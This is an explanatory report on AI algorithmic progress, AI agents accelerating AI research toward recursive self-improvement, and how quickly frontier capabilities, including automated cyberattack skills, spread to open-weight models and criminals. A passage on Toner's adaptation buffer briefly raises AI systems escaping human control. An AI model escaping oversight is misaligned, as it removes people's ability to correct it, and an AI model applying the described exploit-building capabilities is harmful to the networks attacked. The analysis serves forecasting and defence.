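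Another part of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train, though that figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher. Distillation reproduces existing abilities with less computing, but a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model has no teacher to copy. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. When a reader objected that distillation should give a single jump rather than a trend, Byrnes replied that teachers keep improving, so a small model distilled from this year's best is better than one distilled from last year's.

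*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also distinguishes leaders from followers. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, both at the frontier in that analysis, growth in scale accounts for more than the entire rise in scores on a knowledge test. Better methods matter more where developers get similar scores from much smaller models. In those cases, shared methods contributed about as much as each company's own.

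Data may be the largest part of algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests this by combining public training recipes and text collections from different years. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Both changes together gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

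Patel and Han caution that their models were tiny, and that a small network needs more strictly filtered text than a large one. Frontier runs need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. They also think better recipes helped mainly by preventing the numerical breakdowns and memory shortages that come with size, which made huge runs possible. An efficiency ratio measured at 10^19 FLOP does not include that benefit.

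Training models to reason is even harder to classify. Byrnes treats it as a new ability and leaves it out of his efficiency figure. One reader objected that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, which is what an efficiency gain means. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer then takes more computing power to produce.

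### Racing to train GPT-2

A public contest offers cleaner evidence because every competitor has the same task. The NanoGPT speedrun is a race to train a model to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text, using eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

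Over 22 months, that gain averages more than sixfold a year, but most of it came from catching up with existing ideas. METR traced a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants took straight from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6-fold a year. Allowing for better data raises this to about 2.2-fold. Almost all the gain came from doing fewer operations rather than doing them faster.

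The contest rewards tricks that work for one small model and one target, and its founder, Keller Jordan, has noted that some of them are unlikely to scale. Others do scale, such as Muon, an update rule invented for the third record that later helped to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Contestants have not run out of ideas, though in July 2026 METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took very roughly $2,500 worth of human labour.

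OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy beat that model's score for $73, as Willison (2026) quotes him. The cost therefore fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes roughly estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, fitting the software to the chips 2.5, and better learning algorithms 5. By this guess, the algorithms alone improved by about 26% a year.

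### Which rate applies where

The estimates disagree less than they seem to once it is clear what each one covers:

| Source | What the rate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithm only, after the Transformer, since 2018 | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in runs of 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach | Smallest GPT-2 with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
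| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly architecture and scaling rules, as runs grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, including data quality, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including after pretraining (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 10-fold |

Ho gives his latest figure an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, so it is a rough guess. Still, every rate in the table except the lowest is faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capacity every two years, which is about 1.4-fold a year. Efficiency has clearly risen fast. But no single rate fits both a small laboratory and a frontier company, and the twelvefold growth in effective compute is at best a rough description of the frontier during years when clusters were also growing. If efficiency rose 1.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow about sixfold, and with Ho's latest guess it would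 grow fortyfold.

The difference between these estimates matters most if computing stops growing. If efficiency improves with time alone, effective compute would still triple every year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress would stop, because the gains from the Transformer would stop increasing and researchers could not test new methods at larger scales. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that better data probably explains this more than scale-dependent methods do. A freeze on the size of training runs would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress but not end it.

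## How AI speeds up the search for better AI

Researchers find better training methods largely by trial and error. They think of a change, write the code, train small models with and without it, and compare the losses. Most changes fail, and the few that help go on to larger tests and perhaps into the next large training run.

AI companies now hand much of this work to agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor. For example, an agent might propose a change to the update rule, train 20 small models overnight and find that the best one reaches the same loss with 3% less computing. If the change also works at a larger scale, the company can train its next model more efficiently, and that model will be slightly better at proposing changes. People call this loop recursive self-improvement.

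### An early case at Google

In May 2025, Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a working example in *AlphaEvolve*. An engineer gives the system a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores every new version. It saves the best versions and draws on them to start the next round.

AlphaEvolve sped up some of the matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

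Gemini had therefore sped up the training of its own successors, but only slightly, since a 1% saving takes less than a day off a 90-day run. AlphaEvolve also depends on being able to score each candidate solution quickly. An engineer can time a piece of code in seconds, but it may take weeks and thousands of chips to find out whether a new architecture helps in a large training run.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

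A simple growth model shows what the loop's strength depends on:

*growth rate of S ∝ R^λ / S^β*

S is the level of algorithms, measured as their efficiency relative to today's, and R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because ten times as many researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. (It has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla law.)

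With only human researchers, R grows as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, R also depends on S, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If R is proportional to S, the formula becomes

*growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)*

Progress then accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and algorithms take a year to double in efficiency. After that doubling, the growth rate is 15% higher, so the next doubling takes about ten and a half months and the one after that about nine. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though physical limits would end the process long before then. With the two values swapped, algorithms still improve but more and more slowly, with the second doubling taking nearly 14 months and the third nearly 16.

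Nobody has measured either exponent well at the frontier. Even estimates of the past growth of S range from 1.3-fold to tenfold a year.

### Experiments need chips too

The main objection to the case for acceleration is that research takes computing power as well as ideas. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a useful test occupies 1,000 of them for a week. It can run 100 full tests a week, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million. The extra researchers can choose better tests and stop failures sooner, but they can't raise that limit, and they also need chips to run on.

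Economists often express this by splitting research effort into two factors:

*R = labour^s × experiment compute^(1−s)*

If s is one half and the supply of chips is fixed, a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the effort. Progress then accelerates only if s × λ is larger than β. In the example above, s × λ is 0.3 and β is 0.4, so progress now slows down instead of accelerating. More chips would keep progress going, but its pace would then depend on how fast factories can make them.

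This formula may even be too generous, since it lets labour replace chips without limit. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson finds it plausible that scarce computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some methods also help only in larger runs, and adding AI researchers can't replace that growth in scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson argues that this probably weakens the loop only a little. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic gains every few months, too short a time for the scale of their runs to change much, so growth in scale can't explain much of the progress they see. Companies have not published the data that would settle this.

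### What agents can do on their own

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents do in everyday research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers had chosen which tasks to delegate, and the agents finished them without help. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

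The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success rates also varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment.

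Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's success rate. It is also based partly on ratings that Claude produced.

Agents do worse at tasks that call for judgment, METR found in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), its November update. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and the length of task that frontier models can handle had been doubling every four months. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI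 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this divide, since it works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Choosing a research direction is much harder to reward, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. In the growth model, agents therefore add a lot of some kinds of labour and very little of others, and the scarce kinds may hold back the rest.

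### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure, with inside access, how fast a whole company improves its models, which success on single tasks doesn't show. It relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score.

Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The Rundown AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 1.3 to 3. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no control group. Outsiders cannot check the judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

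If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. At the headline rates, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a factor of 4 from chips times a factor of 3 from methods. Doubling the pace means achieving two years' growth in one year, which is a 144-fold increase. Chips still provide only a factor of 4, so methods must provide a factor of 36 instead of 3, which is 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour must then rise by the square of 3.3, or about 11-fold.

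Cotra (2026) makes the same argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, with somewhat different numbers. She estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labour, and raises this to roughly tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold. The two figures are close, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

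There is a simpler explanation for the doubling. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the switch to reasoning models fitted the timing best. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, that it was mainly OpenAI's progress that sped up then. Anthropic's sped up about a year later, by a similar factor. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic's doubling may just be the delayed gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

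METR's account partly allows for this. Cotra takes it to mean that other causes may have started the acceleration, and that AI assistance mainly explains why it has continued. But nostalgebraist's comparison weakens that argument too, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, when agents were too weak to have caused it. METR may have a good answer in the redacted evidence. The public evidence for the doubling is fairly solid, but it doesn't establish the cause.

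Davidson notes that doubts about what made progress double only partly weaken the case for a strong loop. If AI added less labour than METR thinks and progress doubled anyway, each unit of research effort must have produced more than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. He also sees some evidence against the most extreme version of the computing objection, because progress doubled while the growth of training compute did not speed up. It is still unclear whether chips will limit a tenfold acceleration.

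If AI progress doubles in speed, societies have less time to prepare, whatever the cause. For example, if a capability is expected in two years and then takes nine months to spread, defenders who need 30 months to develop a fix will finish three months before it has spread. If the capability arrives in one year instead, the fix still takes 30 months, so they will finish nine months late.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

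In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, partly to argue for shared safety limits based on it. The record covers 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, all tested on predicting the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A third model, with a loss of about 0.76, started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the third model 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which correspond to a probability of about 50%.

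Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

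Scaling laws predict the opposite of this pattern. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. Suppose that the floor for this code is 0.50 (nobody outside OpenAI knows the real value) and that halving the gap takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute. With 12-fold growth a year from GPT-3.5 onwards, the loss would have fallen by about 0.11 a year over the first three years. It actually fell a fifth as fast, so the slow years need explaining at least as much as the fast ones.

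A backlog of human research would explain both. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, recalls in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used computing power it had not been able to use before. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that any other would have to improve on.

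The record gives this account some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach a 2026 level of loss a year early by spending much more on a single run. Larger runs probably explain a good part of the recent fall in loss too, but the record gives dates rather than training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from better methods.

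A change in measurement could also make the break look larger than it was, though the change came in 2024 and so can't explain a break in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model's loss per token can get worse even if it predicts the text just as well. For example, a file with a total loss of 240 has an average loss of 0.80 per token when cut into 300 tokens and 0.89 when cut into 270. That difference is as large as four years of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, progress in the slow years was faster than it looks.

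The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Because every model was tested on the same text, an unlucky sample would shift all the scores together more than it would change the shape of the curve. A bias that grows over time would be more serious. Newer models may have been trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's, for example because it uses the same recent libraries, and would then do better on this test than on other text.

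Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check, because it comes from different models and different data. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR's reading in Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The comparison makes it less likely that the faster fall is purely an artefact, and it fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up.

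AI-driven research explains the later part of the record better than it explains the break. OpenAI must have trained the models of February and March 2026 mostly in the preceding months, and in March its agents still failed at more than three quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Most likely, then, delayed human research and larger runs started the fall, and AI has since helped to continue it. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog of delayed research, unless AI supplies enough new ideas to replace it.

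The break does not show that OpenAI's models as a whole are improving seven times as fast. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. The loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart on Epoch AI's scale.

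Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. This ability can raise test scores while the loss stays the same. OpenAI may have relied mostly on it before 2026 and more on pretraining since then. If so, an index that includes both would rise steadily. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less than its usual reports.

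### How soon AI might do the research alone

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it already had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

The doubling at Anthropic suggests an earlier date. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the same kind of extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. She notes that this is much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Both extrapolations start from METR's report, so they depend heavily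 on one company's index and on evidence the public cannot see. They also assume the loop will keep getting stronger.

Davidson also expects full automation sooner than he used to, but thinks progress might or might not keep accelerating after that. Even if it doesn't, he expects automated research to make progress much faster than it is now.

AI models' weak judgment could delay the full automation of AI research. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. It is unclear how far progress on work a computer can check carries over to work it can't. If little does, agents could run nearly all the experiments while people still decide which ones are worth running.

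## How fast a new capability spreads from the first laboratory

A new capability starts out in one laboratory, however much of the research AI does. It then spreads through three processes. Access means that outsiders can use the model, either through the developer's website or by downloading its parameters. Replication means that another developer can build a model that does the same thing. Adoption means that organisations change how they work to use the capability.

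Suppose a company launches a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Millions of people may have access on the first day, but the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Six months later a rival has built an equivalent and published its parameters, and nobody can impose those controls on people who run it on their own computers. Two years later a hospital may still not have approved a security tool based on either model.

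The diffusion lag, the time a new capability takes to spread beyond the first laboratory, depends on how soon others can access or replicate it. In the readiness inequality, the time defenders take to adopt the capability counts toward the time a society needs to adapt, not toward the diffusion lag. Slow adoption by defenders can therefore leave a society less prepared.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

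Replication gets cheaper because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two:

*performance = f(g(investment))*

The function g converts dollars into FLOP, the function f converts FLOP into performance, and both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

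If a capability costs $100 million today and overall efficiency then rises tenfold, a developer with $10 million can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a company that still spends $100 million gets what would previously have cost $1 billion. The larger company therefore stays ahead, so dangerous capabilities should appear first at the companies that spend most on computing and reach everyone else later.

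In the model, everyone benefits equally from better methods. In practice, leaders keep some methods secret, and their spending has grown faster than their followers' spending. If the largest gains also depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, small developers benefit less even from the methods they know about.

Followers can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing power gives the leader almost no advantage. Some harmful uses may have a similar ceiling, since a thief who only wants to get into one badly defended network gains little from a better model.

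### The cost of matching a known capability

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given score falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Its technical governance team combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), the team selected the models that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model had. It fitted a line through them and took the slope as the yearly fall in computing for that level. The median across levels was 16-fold. An average weighted towards the levels the team trusted more was 57-fold, which it rounded to 60.

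If the price of computing stays the same and the requirement falls r-fold a year, the time for a cost to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

*years = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r)*

A capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after 4.2 years at the older rate of threefold a year. It would take 1.7 years at 16-fold a year and 1.1 years at 60-fold. Cheaper chips shorten these times. If computing per dollar also doubles every two years, the 4.2 years fall to 3.2.

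The estimated gain in training efficiency ranges from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the capability level. The 30,000-fold estimate comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of computing power. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. One critic objected that matching a wasteful model is much easier than matching an efficient one. When the team left out Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell to 44-fold a year, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

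The estimate may be too high for other reasons. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so part of the computing saved in training is used at inference instead. Developers may also have trained them with these tests in mind. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in 2025, their estimates ranged from 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method unreliable.

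MIRI settled on about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. At the slow end, the $100 million capability takes more than six and a half years to fall to $1 million. At the fast end, it takes about ten months. The exact figure deserves little trust, but the critic agreed that threefold is too low for developers who are catching up.

### Learning from a stronger model

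Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know the thing can be done, and often roughly how. They can also use distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Ordinary training text shows a model only which token came next, while a teacher gives a probability for every token that could have come next, perhaps 90% for "Paris" and 4% for "Lyon", so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. A rival that cannot see these probabilities can still buy the teacher's worked solutions to many thousands of problems and train on those.

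The Chinese company Alibaba trained its small model Qwen3-30B-A3B partly on the outputs of larger Qwen models. It came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used for the larger models, but a laboratory that is catching up does not have to train a larger model if one already exists.

A company that withholds its best model also prevents rivals from training their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. How much this delays rivals depends on how heavily they rely on distillation, which outsiders can't easily tell. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. The model itself, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on many tests with about a third as many parameters, which at least suggests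 that Z.ai has good methods of its own.

Using a capability also gets cheaper. By MIRI's weighting, the price per token for a given score fell 82-fold a year. But newer models generate many more tokens, which is why the small Qwen3 model costs more to run than its larger predecessor. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the number of tokens and found that the price of a given test performance fell five- to tenfold a year.

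*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the costs of running simulated cyberattacks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far. An attacker with $10,000 could afford more than 200 runs with GLM-5.2.

### How far behind open-weight models are

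Researchers usually measure this spread by how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made the most recent general comparison, on December 3. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

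The lag measured on any one day depends heavily on when models are released. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher, rather than just not clearly lower.

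Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete and gets nearly the same figure as Epoch AI, even though Mozilla campaigns for open source.

Tests that developers can see in advance probably understate how far behind open-weight models are. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro about two months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the lag at about eight months, using tests it had chosen beforehand, some of them unpublished. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

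In cyberattack skills, the lag seems to have shortened. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. The lower estimate comes from 70 small tasks, and the higher from a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to take over. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

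| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, some unpublished tests, May 2026 | 8 months |

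All these lags start when a company releases a closed model. The diffusion lag starts earlier, when the laboratory first has the capability, so it is longer by the months the company kept the model private. Outsiders can use those months to prepare only if the company tells them about the capability.

A particular ability can also spread faster than the average. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model has strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but Epoch AI's researchers also got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks.

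People who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, so at one byte each it would need ten H100 chips to hold it in memory. People can rent these chips by the hour, though the rental company may notice what they do with them. Those who want to work privately at home have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

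### The lag as time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a capability and ends when the capability is widely available. It therefore equals warning plus diffusion lag, the right-hand side of the readiness inequality.

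Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed capability. Governments can watch the frontier because reaching it takes a huge computing cluster. But the danger from terrorists and criminals lies in fixed capabilities, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, and those keep getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

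Controlling nuclear weapons was difficult even though they depend on a scarce material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists the inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation that this took.

Toner supports limited delays in releasing some models, and better forecasts, because both lengthen the buffer. She would use the time to train the operators of power grids and hospitals, build defensive software with the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Any measure that takes longer than the lag has to start before the first laboratory has the capability, so good forecasts become more valuable as the lag gets shorter.

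Toner acknowledges that the buffer can fail. If someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, there is no lag at all. Several threats may arrive together, or operators may find their old systems too hard to overhaul. She also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of threat.

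### Why organisations are slow to adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast laboratories improve it. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them. Adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories, for example, gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Electricity took almost 40 years to bring large gains because owners first had to rebuild their factories around it and retrain their workers. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, testing and regulation slow adoption further.

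AI may reach users quickly because it spreads over the internet to computers they already own, without new wires or buildings, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use it. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are old for this field, and the models of 2024 could do much less than current ones.

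More recently, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that in programming, where AI is strongest, it raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fit it into existing systems. If writing code is 36% of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the old time, which allows 30% more releases. The true shares may be different, and some of the extra activity may be code of little value.

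A shortage of computing power is probably not the main obstacle to the spread of a new capability, because the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than most organisations can reorganise their work. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months.

### Why attackers need not be slow

Criminals avoid most of the delays that firms face, since they don't need legal approval, staff training or compatibility with a 20-year-old records system. They can also tolerate failure. If an AI agent breaks into 1% of the networks it tries, a gang that tries 2,000 gets into 20, whereas a hospital would never let an agent that fails 99% of the time handle its patients' records.

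Averages are misleading here as well, because the economic effect of AI depends on what millions of firms do, whereas a wave of attacks may need only one capable group. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

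Even when a fix exists, attackers may exploit the flaw before users receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

This is compatible with the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who write mainly about the economy and recommend making society more resilient. Attackers face bottlenecks too. A gang that breaks into ten times as many networks still has to negotiate with its victims and launder the money. How much these bottlenecks matter depends on the field. A criminal can download a model and attack a network the same day, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practice.

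## How AI changes the contest between software attackers and defenders

Software attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, which let someone make a program do things its developers never intended. For example, a program may reserve space in memory for a 100-character name but never check the length of the name it receives. A longer name overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and the program may crash or run instructions hidden in the extra text.

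### From flaw to fix

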